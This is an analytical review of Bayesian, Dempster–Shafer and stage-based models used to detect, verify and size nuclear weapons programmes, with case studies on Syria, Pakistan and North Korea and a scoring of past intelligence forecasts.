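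The analyst also has to understand why the probability changed. Baker and colleagues argue that people are reluctant to trust a model whose logic they can't follow, and have trouble repairing it when its performance gets worse. Baker's team found Bayesian networks relatively easy for users to interpret. PNNL's facility network has written documentation that also serves as training material for non-experts.

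### Testing whether non-experts reach the experts' answers

PNNL validated the regime-participation network by comparing non-experts' conclusions with those of specialists. A good result would prove less if the non-experts could have done as well without the network, so the test needs a comparison group that judges the same countries from the same evidence unaided.

It also needs a measure that allows for lucky agreement. Most countries participate in the regime to some extent, so two people who always answered "yes" would agree every time without knowing anything. A common correction is Cohen's kappa:

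κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Suppose specialists and non-experts each answer "yes" for 80% of countries. They would agree on 0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2 = 68% of countries by chance alone. If the network raised agreement from 84% to 92%, kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, would rise from 0.50 to 0.75, a bigger improvement than the 8-point rise in raw agreement.

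A third group should receive the documentation but not the network, because reading a good explanation of what specialists look for may be enough to improve a non-expert's judgement. If this group agreed with the specialists as often as the network's users did, PNNL could replace the software with a handbook.

The specialists' own rankings have correlations as low as 0.2, so no group can closely match all three. The fairest target for a group's score is therefore how often one specialist agrees with another, because a non-expert who reached that level could stand in for a specialist as well as a second specialist could.

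### When the experts are wrong

High agreement would show only that the network passes on the specialists' judgement, whose value depends on how often the specialists are right. The table gives the share of cases that non-experts would get right, assuming that the question has a yes-or-no answer and that non-experts agree with specialists equally often whether the specialists are right or wrong.

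| Specialists are right | Non-experts agree with them 70% of the time | Non-experts agree with them 90% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| 80% of the time | 62% | 74% |
| 60% of the time | 54% | 58% |
| 40% of the time | 46% | 42% |

A network that raises non-experts' agreement with specialists from 70% to 90% helps a lot when the specialists are reliable, makes little difference when they are right only 60% of the time, and does harm when they are usually wrong. That last situation (the bottom row) is plausible in the cases that matter most, because a state that hides a programme is trying to make specialists reach the wrong conclusion.

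A shared network could also remove a useful safeguard. When analysts judge a site independently, one may notice something the others missed. But if they all use the same probability tables, they will tend to make the same mistake, and their agreement will look like confirmation.

Baker and colleagues set a higher standard for signatures in general. They use "fidelity" to mean how well a model detects or predicts the real phenomenon, and they measure it with statistics such as the rate of false alarms. Baker's slides report such results from the initiative's work on bioforensics, which traces biological samples to their source. One network estimated which growth medium a laboratory had used for a sample. The team scored it by the natural logarithm of the probability it gave to the true medium. A probability of 80% scores −0.22, while 1% scores −4.61, so confident errors lower the score sharply.

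A related model searched journal articles for institutions with experience of the method indicated by a sample. In a test on 52 articles that the team had classified by hand, it scored 0.7 ± 0.2 on a scale where 1 is perfect, compared with 0.5 ± 0.1 for random guessing. The result is weak because the two ranges overlap, but users can judge from it how much to trust the model, which they could not do from any amount of agreement with experts.

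The nuclear networks are harder to score because the truth about a hidden programme may never come out. *A proposed validation framework for expert elicited Bayesian Networks* (Pitchforth and Mengersen, 2013) treats this as a general difficulty with networks built from expert opinion and proposes a framework based on validation methods from related disciplines. Checking the parts of a network separately helps, because outside specialists can criticise its arrows and categories even when nobody can check its final probability.

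Modellers could give PNNL's facility network a harder test than this. Inspectors have visited many nuclear sites, and there are plenty of ordinary warehouses and factories whose use nobody disputes. Modellers could give non-experts old photographs and public records of both, with the names removed, and count how often the network helped them identify the true use. This would also measure false alarms. The test would still leave out sites that a government had tried hard to disguise. To cover those, modellers need past cases in which the truth eventually emerged, such as the Syrian one that PNNL also studied.

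## Syria before 2007, and models that admit unknown probabilities

In September 2007, an Israeli airstrike exposed a nuclear reactor that Syria had been building in secret. It resembled a North Korean reactor used for weapons, and almost nothing about it had been made public. *Technosocial Modeling for Determining the Status and Nature of a State’s Nuclear* (Gastelum and Harvey, 2009) reports PNNL's attempt to find out whether an analyst with only public sources could have noticed beforehand that something was wrong.

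The team used ProSPECT (Proactive Scenario Production, Evidence Collection, and Testing), a PNNL program based on Dempster–Shafer theory, a generalisation of Bayesian probability. ProSPECT doesn't need conditional probability tables. Sanfilippo, Baddeley and colleagues (2007) argue in *A Layered Dempster-Shafer Approach to Scenario Construction and Analysis* that with this approach analysts have to supply less information than they would for a Bayesian network, because they don't have to specify a probability for every combination of facts.

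### Belief and plausibility

With ordinary probabilities, an analyst has to divide 100% between "reactor" and "no reactor". If the analyst gives each 50%, a reader can't tell whether there is strong evidence on both sides or no evidence. In Dempster–Shafer theory, the analyst can leave some of the weight uncommitted.

Suppose the evidence gives 0.3 to "reactor" and 0.1 to "no reactor", and leaves 0.6 uncommitted. The belief in a reactor is the weight committed to it. The plausibility is the most that belief could become if all the uncommitted weight went the same way:

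belief = 0.3

plausibility = 0.3 + 0.6 = 0.9

For "no reactor", the belief is 0.1 and the plausibility 0.7.

Other US weapons laboratories have used the same approach. *Evaluation of Risk from Acts of Terrorism* (Darby, 2006) applied it at Sandia to the likelihood, success and consequences of attacks. Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Open World Dempster-Shafer Theory/The Transferable Belief Model with Intervals* recommends it for combining data when samples are small or prior knowledge is incomplete.

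In ProSPECT, the analyst puts a hypothesis at the top, sub-hypotheses below it and evidence at the bottom. The analyst then gives each piece of evidence two ratings on a seven-point scale. "Confidence" is how far the analyst thinks the evidence is true or false, and "strength" is how far it supports or undermines the hypothesis above. Analysts generally have more confidence in government reports and peer-reviewed journals than in press articles and blogs. The program turns the ratings into numbers and averages them.

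Averaging is an odd choice because agreement between independent sources doesn't increase belief. If a second source also gives 0.3, 0.1 and 0.6, the average belief in a reactor stays at 0.3, however many such sources are added. Dempster's rule, the theory's usual method, multiplies the weights, discards contradictory combinations and rescales the rest. With two such sources, belief rises to 0.48 and plausibility falls to 0.86. Averaging does keep an analyst who enters the same report twice under different names from becoming more confident. But it also prevents many weak signs from adding up to a strong case, which is the main reason to build a pathway model.

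### Three questions about Syria

The team built three models. It used the first to look for signs of any nuclear activity, such as official statements, university programmes, international projects and imports. It used the second to compare the known activities with Syria's declared energy goals, and the third to examine the country's political situation. The team tested each hypothesis alongside its opposite.

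| Hypothesis | Belief | Plausibility |
|---|---|---|
| Nuclear activities are likely | 48% | 100% |
| Nuclear activities are not likely | 0% | 67% |
| Activities appear consistent with declared energy goals | 8% | 98% |
| Activities do not appear consistent with those goals | 3% | 79% |
| The political situation gives no cause for concern | 1% | 86% |
| The political situation could give cause for concern | 15% | 99% |

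The first question could be answered without a model, since Syria had an Atomic Energy Commission, a university research reactor and joint projects with the IAEA. The reactor alone is enough to answer it, so belief should have been close to 100%. Gastelum and Harvey attribute the uncertainty to doubts about Syria's part in nuclear cooperation organisations. Those doubts shouldn't matter once there is a reactor, but they lowered the belief because the model averages the evidence.

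The paired results are also inconsistent. If 48% of the weight supports nuclear activities being likely, the plausibility of the opposite can be at most 52%, but the reported figure is 67%. The team seems to have scored the two hypotheses separately.

The second result slightly favours consistency, which is the wrong conclusion because Syria was building a secret reactor at the time. This model considers whether each facility's location, imports, cost and security suit its declared purpose, so it can assess only facilities the analyst knows about. A state could appear consistent by running a few modest facilities openly and hiding the rest.

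The third model came closest to a warning. It picked up regional tensions, Syria's pursuit of chemical weapons, its opaque record on arms control, and the fact that its leaders had never publicly denounced any nuclear weapons except Israel's. The largest source of uncertainty was the strength of Syria's safeguards and export controls. But this evidence, like a propensity score, couldn't show that Syria had started to build anything.

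The team kept the models separate, with no combined score, so that analysts could interpret each in light of the others, and suggested a decision tree as one way to do so. Gastelum and Harvey therefore used judgement to reach their overall conclusion that the results were illustrative but inconclusive, and did not show a pronounced need for concern.

### Why the result was inconclusive

Gastelum and Harvey attribute this result to high uncertainty, which came from both the analyst's confidence in the evidence and the strengths assigned to the sub-hypotheses. They expect such uncertainty with secretive states, and say that, in hindsight, the models may have been unable to detect Syria's hidden work. They also had little time and used relatively little evidence.

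The project judged its models by whether they could indicate that something was amiss. Gastelum and Harvey suggest that the uncertainty might itself have been a reason to watch Syria more closely, but concede that it could also have led analysts to dismiss the threat. Uncertainty rises when a government is secretive, but also when the analyst runs out of time, so treating it as a warning requires a comparison with a harmless state about which equally little is known. If the models produced the same wide ranges for that state, Syria's ranges would not indicate that anything was amiss.

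The test may also have been easier than intended. The evidence was meant to predate September 2007, but the source list includes a December 2007 newspaper report about a smuggler's offer to sell Syria nuclear weapons, and several studies from 2008. A later source can describe earlier facts, but its author already knew what to look for. If hindsight influenced the evidence, the lack of a clear warning is even less encouraging.

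The proposed changes are mostly additions. The consistency model would cover the history of the nuclear programme, electricity supply and demand, whether the economy's inputs match its outputs, and academic work that goes beyond the declared goals. It would also examine whether the energy goals are realistic. The political model would add leadership, national prestige and guarantees of fuel supply. Gastelum and Harvey also want a more systematic way of collecting evidence.

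Some of these would help. Leadership was missing from PNNL's propensity network too, and unrealistic energy goals could reveal a cover story. But with averaging, each new sub-hypothesis that has little evidence beneath it will probably widen the ranges further.

PNNL's most useful proposal is to run the models on other kinds of state, including advanced nuclear states that nobody expects to build weapons and moderately capable states in tense regions. This would show how often the models raise false alarms, which the Texas A&M tests never measured. PNNL expected each case to take six to twelve months and cost $30,000 to $40,000, so even a dozen would have been fairly cheap.

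### Leaving probabilities open in a Bayesian network

Researchers at Imperial College London and AWE, which makes Britain's nuclear warheads, kept the Bayesian network but allowed its tables to contain unknown probabilities. *Confidence analysis for nuclear arms control* (Beaumont, Evans and colleagues) introduced the idea, and *Constrained Bayesian Networks* (Beaumont and Huth, 2017) set out the full theory. An entry in a table can be a symbol, such as x, and the modeller adds whatever is known about it, such as a range or that it is half as large as another entry. The network then represents every ordinary Bayesian network that has the same diagram and satisfies these constraints.

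Beaumont and Huth illustrate this with a wet lawn. The probability of rain is between 10% and 30%, and the probability that the sprinkler is on is half that, so both probability tables depend on a single unknown. The probability that the lawn is wet ranges from 16% to 35%. If the neighbour's lawn is wet, the range becomes 47% to 66%.

To find these limits, a program writes the required probability as a formula in x and passes it to a solver, which checks whether any values can satisfy a set of equations and inequalities. The solver first checks whether any permitted x makes the probability at least 50%. If so, the program tries a higher figure, and if not, a lower one. It keeps halving the range that could contain the maximum until the range is as narrow as the user needs, and finds the minimum in the same way.

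A user can also ask whether a statement is true for at least one permitted set of probabilities, or for all of them. For example, "The lawn is less than 30% likely to be wet" is true for some permitted sets but not all.

Beaumont, in *Model-based analysis of nuclear arms control verification processes*, applies the same idea to games and calculates how the equilibrium changes as the uncertain payoffs vary. This method would suit the Jülich inspection game, whose result depends heavily on how much a state minds being caught.

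### Inspecting a weapon without seeing it

The main case study is about disarmament, not the search for a hidden programme. One invented nation, the host, presents a box that it says contains a nuclear weapon. Inspectors from another nation must check this claim without seeing inside the box, because the weapon's design is secret. They use an information barrier, a detector that shows a green light if it finds plutonium of the agreed composition and a red light otherwise.

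The host builds a pool of these devices. The inspectors choose one or two to use and take others away to check for tampering, but they can't check the ones they used. A host can cheat by tampering with the devices, putting a substitute plutonium source in the box, or both. A portal monitor should stop anyone from bringing radioactive material in or out.

Beaumont, Day and colleagues report in *An in-depth case study* that they took the device's error rates from experiments on a real prototype built by Britain and Norway, but chose some of the other probabilities arbitrarily. The arbitrary ones are the obvious ones to treat as unknown. The table gives the main results.

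| What the team left open | Probability calculated | Lowest | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| How a cheating host would cheat | Inspectors find tampering | About 0% | 19.7% |
| Whether the portal monitor works | First device shows green, after checks find no tampering | 56.1% | 78.9% |
| Which plutonium compositions to expect | First device shows green | 65.8% | 71.0% |
| Inspectors' skill | Extra chance of finding tampering by checking five devices instead of one, if the host is cheating | 7 points | 17 points |

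The last row best shows why the method is useful. Nobody knows how skilled the inspectors would be, but checking five devices is better than checking one at every level of skill. This result assumes that skill is the same in both cases. If it can differ between them, the advantage of checking five devices ranges from minus 7 to 31 points, because the program can then compare highly skilled inspectors who check one device with unskilled ones who check five.

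The first row shows that checking devices does nothing to catch a host that uses only a substitute source, so Beaumont and Huth recommend a portal monitor. They also find that the detection probability stays within one point of its maximum as long as the chance that a cheating host uses only this method is below about 5%. The detection probability seems to be simply 19.7% times the chance that a cheating host tampers with the devices at all, and one point is about 5% of 19.7%. The 5% threshold therefore follows from the arithmetic and is not evidence for their suggestion that something else, such as the inspectors' skill, is limiting detection.

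The portal monitor has a much larger effect on the light than the expected composition does. But the comparison is a little unfair, because the team varied the monitor's reliability from 0% to 100% and each uncertain composition figure by only 5 points either way.

Beaumont and colleagues also use the network to infer from the light whether the monitor is working. If devices show green 60% of the time, the network gives a 17% chance that it isn't. They rightly advise caution, because after 100 inspections a green rate of 60% has a standard error of about 5 points, and a true rate of 65% would imply a 39% chance that the monitor isn't working.

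Beaumont and Huth also compare pools of ten and twenty devices, supposing that a nation acts if the probability of finding tampering exceeds some threshold. The networks for the two pools always support the same decision for thresholds above about 26%, but this seems to be because neither network can produce a higher probability, so neither would ever lead the nation to act. Their agreement is therefore a weak reason for negotiators to save money by settling on ten devices.

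The method can also show that a conclusion is fragile. Beaumont and Huth calculated how sensitive the chance of finding tampering is to the inspectors' skill. Their sensitivity score ranged from 1.17 to 3.58 across the mixes of cheating methods they allowed, whereas a score below 1 would mean that small errors in estimating skill hardly matter. Inspectors would therefore need a good estimate of their own skill, whichever mix the host used.

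The method takes a lot of computing. Some formulas ran to about 25 megabytes of text, too large for the solver, so the team replaced them with simpler approximations. Because the nations are invented, the study can't show whether the true probabilities would fall inside the ranges.

### When the range is too wide

The invented state in the first section imports machine tools and has a large workshop. Suppose the analyst will say only that the prior probability of a weapons programme is between 2% and 10%. The two signs together multiply the odds by 24 if they are independent, or by 9 if aerospace growth could explain both, and the analyst doesn't know which is right. The posterior probability is then anywhere from 16% to 73%, so an agency that investigates whenever the probability exceeds 50% can't tell whether to investigate.

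The agency can use the range to decide what to find out next. Settling on a prior of 5% would narrow the range to between 32% and 56%, which still leaves the decision open. But if specialists establish that aerospace growth could explain both signs, the range becomes 16% to 50%. The probability is then at most 50% under every permitted prior, so the agency can move on without agreeing on one.

Even if nobody can narrow the range, an agency still has to decide whether to investigate. If it acted on the upper figure, it would have investigated Syria, where the plausibility of concern was 99%, but probably also most other states that publish little. It would have ignored Syria if it waited for the lower figure to pass 50%. Many officials would choose a number in between, which would again be a single probability, but one that nobody else could inspect.

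Worst-case ranges also widen quickly as a network grows. Suppose the prior is 5% and there are five independent signs, each with a likelihood ratio between 1.5 and 2.7. The posterior then ranges from 29% to 88%, and a ratio of 2 for every sign gives 63%. To reach either end, the analyst has to be wrong in the same direction about all five signs. That is unlikely if five specialists judged one sign each, but quite possible if one overconfident specialist judged them all. Modellers could publish the best estimate of 63% alongside the range.

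Probability ranges cover only the doubts the modeller has thought to include. Beaumont and Huth's method can compare two networks with different diagrams, which helps when modellers disagree about the arrows, but someone must first draw both diagrams.

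## Stanford's models of Pakistan and North Korea

A government that is certain a rival has a nuclear weapons programme still needs to know how long it has to respond and how many weapons to expect. Researchers at Stanford University built one model to estimate how far a programme has progressed and another to estimate its size. They applied the first to Pakistan and the second to North Korea, which bought a starter set of centrifuges from the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan in the 1990s.

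### A programme that moves in stages

*Probabilistic Analysis of a Country's Program to Acquire Nuclear Weapons* embeds a semi-Markov decision process in a Bayesian network. In a semi-Markov process, a programme is in one stage at a time, such as research or building a plant. It stays there for an uncertain period, then moves to another stage. Shenvi, Bunnin and Smith (2020), in *A Bayesian decision support system for counteracting activities of terrorist groups*, use the same kind of process to follow hidden preparations for an attack. They define it with two quantities:

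pᵢⱼ = probability that the next stage after i is j

qᵢⱼ = distribution of the time spent in stage i, if the next stage is j

The second quantity matters because the time a programme has already spent in a stage is evidence of where it will go next. For example, an invented state researching enrichment might have a 70% chance of building a plant, after two to six years, and a 30% chance of giving up, after four to eight years, with each whole number of years equally likely. If five years pass and it has done neither, only one of the five possible times for building a plant remains (six years), compared with three of the five for giving up (six, seven and eight years). The probability that it will build the plant has therefore fallen from 70% to 44%. In an ordinary Markov process, the probability would still be 70%, because the time already spent in a stage does not affect what comes next.

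A stage model also updates its estimates as time passes. If analysts last saw a plant under construction three years ago, the probability that the state has finished it rises every month, even if they learn nothing new. The Texas A&M network's probabilities change only when someone enters new evidence.

The word "decision" means that the probabilities depend partly on what leaders choose. In the Stanford model, each decision maker directs the programme in response to domestic, international and security influences, and the Bayesian network supplies the probability distributions for the time between stages. In the invented state, a hardline leader might have a 90% chance of continuing the programme and a reformer a 30% chance. If the two are equally likely to be in power, the programme has a 60% chance of continuing. If a rival then tests a weapon, the figures might rise to 95% and 80%. The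 overall chance would then be 88%, and it would depend much less on who is in power.

Experts usually supply percentages like these. Koller (2013), in *Probabilistic Models for Agents' Beliefs and Decisions*, calculates them instead, by setting out the decision maker's options and preferences and assuming a rational choice. The analyst can also reason backwards from an action to facts that only the decision maker knows. The method means asking experts far fewer questions, but if the analyst is wrong about what the decision maker wants, every probability that depends on their choice will be wrong too.

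A related model, in *Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* (2018), describes a foreign nuclear programme by the state's objectives and industrial base, both of which can change. It calculates when an analyst should issue a warning, given how much notice each possible response needs. If sanctions take two years to work, a warning one year before the first weapon is too late for them, however confident the analyst is by then.

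### Pakistan as a demonstration

*Analysis of national strategies for combating the proliferation of nuclear weapons* (Caswell, 2010) models the nuclear programmes of Pakistan and South Africa. Pakistan had tested nuclear weapons twelve years earlier, in 1998, so the model demonstrated the framework on a known case rather than predicting an outcome. Elmore later ran the Pakistan case through the Texas A&M network too. Caswell concludes that the results show the framework can accurately represent different scenarios. As with Elmore's runs, this is a modest achievement because the modeller already knew what had happened.

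Pakistan's history is also a weak test of the part of the model that deals with leaders. The programme began in 1972 under Zulfikar Ali Bhutto. Khan's *Pakistan Political Transitions and Nuclear Management* recounts that a military coup brought down Bhutto's government in July 1977 and that President Zia-ul-Haq died in a plane crash eleven years later. The programme outlasted both men. The Nonproliferation Policy Education Center's *Could Anything Be Done to Stop Them* says it persisted because Pakistani leaders were obsessed with matching India. If that is right, Pakistan resembles the invented state after its rival's test, and a model that ignored who was in power would fit the record about as well. South Africa, which built weapons and then dismantled them, is a harder case for such a model.

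The end date is open to interpretation too. Pakistan could probably have built a weapon by the late 1980s but didn't test one until 1998, after India's tests that year. A model that predicted success in 1988 would be about right if the last stage is being able to build a weapon, but ten years early if it is testing one. The modeller would have to define the last stage before seeing the result.

A real test would give the model only what outsiders knew in, say, 1975, and use it to calculate the probability that the country would succeed at each later date. Even this would give only one result per country. If the Stanford model had given a 60% probability to the period when Pakistan succeeded and a cruder model had given it 30%, Pakistan's success in that period would favour the Stanford model by a likelihood ratio of just 2.

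The group went on to use the method to recommend policy. Caswell, Howard and Paté-Cornell (2011), in *Analysis of National Strategies to Counter a Country's Nuclear Weapons Program*, looked for the US strategy towards Iran with the lowest overall cost, including the cost of its consequences. Caswell's thesis had already identified an optimal mix of military, diplomatic and economic measures, and examined how the analysis depended on who led Iran and on the chance of an attack on the United States or its allies.

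The National Academies' *Risk Analysis Methods for Nuclear War and Nuclear Terrorism* (2023) says analysts should validate every model before using it, and warns that network models become harder to use as the number of options grows. A model with five stages, two possible leaders and three influences that are each either high or low has 80 combinations (5 × 2 × 8). Each combination needs its own probabilities for the next stage and its own distribution of times, and two historical cases provide far too little data to estimate them.

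*Games, Risks, and Analytics*, which compares this model with three others, suggests that such models help decision makers avoid mistakes like focusing too much on the short term, a claim that depends less on exact probabilities. For example, a modeller who has to write down what Iran might do after an airstrike will at least consider that it might rebuild in secret.

### How many centrifuges could North Korea build?

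In November 2010, North Korean officials showed Siegfried Hecker and other Stanford researchers a centrifuge plant at Yongbyon, the country's main nuclear site. The officials said it could produce 8,000 separative work units (SWU, a measure of enrichment work) a year. Such plants are easy to hide, so there could well have been others.

*A Bayesian Model to Assess the Size of North Korea's Uranium Enrichment* (Bistline, Blum and colleagues, 2015) estimated how much enrichment North Korea could do with the parts and materials it had probably bought or made.

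The team began with a list of 30 components, materials and pieces of equipment. Two experts picked seven that might be in short supply, and the team assumed that North Korea had enough of the other 23. For most of the seven, Hecker and his colleague Chaim Braun estimated how much North Korea had received from each of five possible sources. They gave a low and a high figure for each, with a 10% chance that the true amount was below the low figure and a 10% chance that it was above the high one. The team fitted a probability curve to each pair of figures. A Bayesian network combined these curves with the chance that each source had supplied the item at all and the chance that North Korea could make it domestically.

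A program then drew one possible set of stocks at random and calculated the largest capacity that North Korea could have built from it:

maximise: c₁x₁ + c₂x₂ + c₃x₃

for every item k: aₖ₁x₁ + aₖ₂x₂ + aₖ₃x₃ ≤ sₖ

Here x₁, x₂ and x₃ are the numbers of centrifuges of three designs, and the c's are their capacities. The a's are the amounts of item k that each design needs, and sₖ is the stock of that item. An item is a binding constraint if it runs out first and so prevents further expansion. The program repeated the calculation 10,000 times, which gave the probability of each level of capacity and how often each item was binding.

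### The scarcest input

A hypothetical factory illustrates the principle. Each machine it makes needs one bearing, one casing and one controller. With 900 bearings, 1,400 casings and 5,000 controllers, it can make 900 machines. Another thousand controllers would make no difference, and unlimited bearings would raise the total only to 1,400, when the casings would run out. An outsider who knew only the number of bearings would still know that the factory couldn't make more than 900 machines. That makes the supply of the scarcest input useful to know, whether it is a centrifuge part or, perhaps, the chips needed for AI.

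When stocks are uncertain, an analyst who works from the average of each input can overestimate output. Suppose the factory has either 600 or 1,200 bearings, with equal probability, and independently either 600 or 1,200 casings. The average is 900 of each, so the analyst will predict 900 machines. But the factory can make 1,200 only if both stocks are large, which has a probability of 25%. Otherwise it can make 600, so the true average is 750. The error grows with the number of inputs that might run short. Bistline and colleagues avoid it by drawing whole sets of stocks at random.

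If the same smuggler supplied both parts, the two stocks would probably be large or small together. In the extreme case, the factory would have a 50% chance of making 1,200 machines, and the average would go back up to 900. An analyst who wrongly assumed independence would therefore underestimate the factory's output, whereas the same assumption led to an overestimate for the aerospace industry.

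### The results for North Korea

| Version of the model | Median capacity (SWU a year) | Chance of exceeding 8,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Main version | 35,400 | 81% |
| Suppliers' decisions linked | 52,200 | 86% |
| Unlimited pivot bearings | 43,300 | – |
| No limits on any of the materials | Over 170,000 | – |

The most likely capacity in the main version was about 35,000 SWU a year, which the team equates to four to six weapons annually. The estimated chance that North Korea had almost no capacity was 14%.

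Pivot bearings were the most common bottleneck, in 36% of the runs, followed by maraging steel (a very strong alloy) and high-strength aluminium. Removing the limit on bearings raised the median by only 22%, because one of the other materials soon ran out instead. Removing all the limits raised it almost fivefold. This suggests that a state that gets round one export restriction gains relatively little as long as the others hold.

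Bistline and colleagues are more pessimistic about export controls. They simulated restrictions on controller units that cut the chance of obtaining them from China, Europe or Russia from 95% to 5%, and capacity barely changed. They take this as support for the view that controls don't usually stop a determined state. But controllers were almost never the bottleneck in the first place, so the result is weak evidence about controls on items that are.

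The 14% chance of almost no capacity comes from two of the experts' estimates. North Korea needed ring magnets and special oils to run any centrifuges, and the model treats each as either freely available or unavailable. The experts put the chances of having them at 90% and 95%, so the chance of having both is 0.90 × 0.95, or about 86%. In the other 14% of runs, the plant was in effect a mock-up.

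Hecker, who had seen the plant, thought there was less than a 5% chance that it was a mock-up, and lowered this to 1 or 2% after satellite images showed construction nearby. His visit was probably the best evidence available, but the calculation of stocks doesn't seem to use it. Changing only the 14% to 5% would raise the chance of exceeding 8,000 SWU from 81% to about 90%.

The same two items, magnets and oils, explain the 86% in the table. When the team allowed for countries being more willing to export if others were doing so, the chance that North Korea's capacity exceeded 8,000 SWU rose to the chance that it had both items. Almost every run in which North Korea could operate centrifuges therefore gave it more capacity than it had claimed.

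This headline finding adds less than it seems to, because satellite images had already shown that the Yongbyon centrifuge hall doubled in size between 2010 and August 2013. If North Korea filled the extension with similar machines, that hall alone would have had a capacity of about 16,000 SWU. The team says its analysis supports Hecker's intuition that North Korea had more capacity than it admitted, but Hecker helped choose the seven items and estimate the stocks. The model therefore mostly shows what his beliefs about imports imply, which is useful but doesn't independently confirm his intuition.

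The capacity figures are also closer to an upper limit than to a best estimate. The model assumes that North Korea uses its stocks as well as possible, has plenty of the 23 other items, and never runs short of trained staff or electricity. If the experts were right about the stocks, the true capacity was probably lower. But they could have underestimated them, for example by missing a supplier. Bistline and colleagues call all their numbers illustrative, and concede that their estimates aren't necessarily better than earlier ones that gave scenarios without probabilities.

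### What another piece of information is worth

New information about a stock is useful only if that stock might be the bottleneck. If an analyst of the invented factory learns that it has 1,200 casings, the expected number of machines rises from 750 to 900, but learning that it has 10,000 controllers instead of 5,000 doesn't change the estimate. For North Korea, the most useful information would therefore be about its bearings, steel and aluminium, and about whether it had the magnets and oils.

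Bistline and colleagues built a separate network for updating the stocks when somebody detects a smuggled shipment. They assumed that each shipment has the same chance of detection, so the number of detections follows a binomial distribution. For example, if a state has received either 10 or 30 shipments, each with a 10% chance of detection, four detections are about 16 times as probable with 30 shipments as with 10. Four detections would therefore raise a 10% prior probability of 30 shipments to 64%.

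In the team's hypothetical case, observers detect four sea shipments of aluminium from China. This shifts the whole distribution of enrichment capacity upwards, since aluminium is often the bottleneck. But it also raises the expected amount of Chinese aluminium by more than five times the experts' high figure, which they had given only a 10% chance of being too low. After four detections, the estimate evidently depends much more on the assumed shipment size and detection rate than on the experts' beliefs about the stock.

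Finding nothing would be much less informative, because before any detections the network gives a 58% chance that no shipment of aluminium from China is detected. The network also assumes that every reported detection is true and that smugglers never change their routes after losing a shipment. Both are risky assumptions when a supplier wants to mislead customs officers.

### The record since 2014

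Later evidence makes the mock-up theory very hard to believe. In September 2024, North Korean state media published photographs of Kim Jong Un touring a hall full of centrifuges. *DPRK Comparison to Historical and Current Nuclear Programmes* (Laderman, Gough and colleagues, 2026) describes North Korea as still expanding enrichment. This evidence fits the Stanford team's view that the plant shown to Hecker was not the whole programme, but it can't confirm how large the programme was in 2014, because the programme has had twelve years to grow since then.

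The figure of 35,000 SWU is much harder to check. If North Korea had kept enriching enough uranium for four to six weapons a year, it would have produced enough for roughly 50 to 70 by now, but nobody outside the country can count the material. The Verification Research, Training and Information Centre (VERTIC) in London has modelled North Korea's fuel cycle from the uranium mines onwards, using satellite images and different scenarios for enrichment. It would be somewhat reassuring if its totals matched Stanford's, but both would still depend on assumptions about plants that inspectors can't enter.

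The amount of fissile material also sets only an upper limit on the number of weapons. Laderman and colleagues report estimates that China has enough for about 1,000 warheads but has built around 620, because strategy has shaped its arsenal more than supply has. They think a shortage of material still limits North Korea's arsenal, though this may ease as enrichment expands. If it does, analysts who infer the arsenal's size from centrifuge parts will increasingly overestimate it. They will need to look instead at whatever has become scarce, such as missiles, or at how many weapons the leadership wants.

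## What the historical tests show

The nuclear models were built to answer different questions, so no single score can rank them. The table compares those questions, the sources of their probabilities and how the models' makers tried the models out.

| Model | Question | Source of probabilities | Cases tried | Kind of test | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Texas A&M network | Which route will a state take? | Experts, motives and resources | Nine programmes (Mella), six (Elmore) | Past cases | Usually right by the end, but late |
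| PNNL propensity network | Will a state seek weapons? | Datasets and three experts | Sixteen states in detail | Comparison with scholars' classifications | Worse than always answering "very low" |
| PNNL networks for non-experts | Will a country join treaties? Does a site match its declared use? | Specialists | Countries' treaty participation | Agreement with specialists | Measures agreement, not accuracy |
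| PNNL Syria models | Was something amiss? | One team's ratings of evidence | Syria before 2007 | Past case | Inconclusive |
| Jülich path analysis | Which paths should inspectors cover? | Expert grades | Invented state | Trial run | Program works, ranking untested |
| Imperial and AWE network | Can inspectors trust a weapon check? | Prototype data and ranges | Invented nations | Case study | Ranges that nobody can check |
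| Stanford stage model | How far along is a programme? | Mostly experts | Pakistan, South Africa | Past cases | Plausible picture, no score |
| Stanford supply model | How much can a state enrich? | Two experts | North Korea | Live estimate | True capacity still unknown |

Only some of these tests could have produced evidence against the models. PNNL's propensity network disagreed with the scholars' classifications, and the Syria models failed to give a warning. The Texas A&M network picked the wrong weapons material at several dates, but its last pieces of evidence made the right answer almost obvious. The trials on invented states could only have revealed errors in the software.

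A harder test would compare a forecast that had a date and a probability with what later happened. None of the works on these models reports such a test. White and colleagues, for example, say their 2016 paper is mainly meant to demonstrate the benefits of using a Bayesian network. The North Korean estimate was made before anyone knew the answer, but nobody outside the country can check it. Intelligence agencies, however, have made dated forecasts about proliferation since the 1950s, and scholars have scored many of them.

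### How well intelligence agencies did

Miller (2021) scored close to 200 US assessments of whether foreign countries intended to get nuclear weapons. They date from 1957 to 1966 and come from National Intelligence Estimates, the US intelligence agencies' joint judgements, which normally covered the following ten years. Close to 80% were correct, meaning that they gave an event more than a 50% chance and it happened in the stated period, or less than a 50% chance and it didn't.

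The figures below show a sharp change that the average obscures. They come from the *Online Appendix for “Learning to Predict Proliferation”* or are calculated from its tables. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and one who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

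| | 1957–58 | 1960–66 |
|---|---|---|
| Assessments scored | 43 | 156 |
| Correct | 49% | 87% |
| Correct if analysts had always predicted restraint | 58% | 64% |
| Wrong predictions of proliferation | 18 | 8 |
| Wrong predictions of restraint | 4 | 13 |
| Brier score | About 0.38 | About 0.12 |
| Brier score for always giving the period's average rate | 0.24 | 0.23 |

In the 1950s, the analysts would have done better by assuming that nobody wanted a bomb. When they treated something as certain, they were right only 43% of the time. From 1960 onwards that figure was 94%, and they easily beat both simple rules. Over the whole period they did about as well on the six countries that have built weapons (79% correct) as on the others (80%), so they weren't scoring well merely by expecting restraint.

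Miller concludes that the analysts learned from their early failures. The appendix covers other explanations, such as the Corona spy satellites that the United States introduced in 1959. But the nuclear programmes that Corona photographed were mostly in countries like China and India, while the estimates improved for allies such as West Germany and Japan. After allowing for other factors, accuracy rose by about 70 percentage points for countries that the agencies had marked as intelligence targets in 1958, compared with a statistically insignificant 14 points for the rest.

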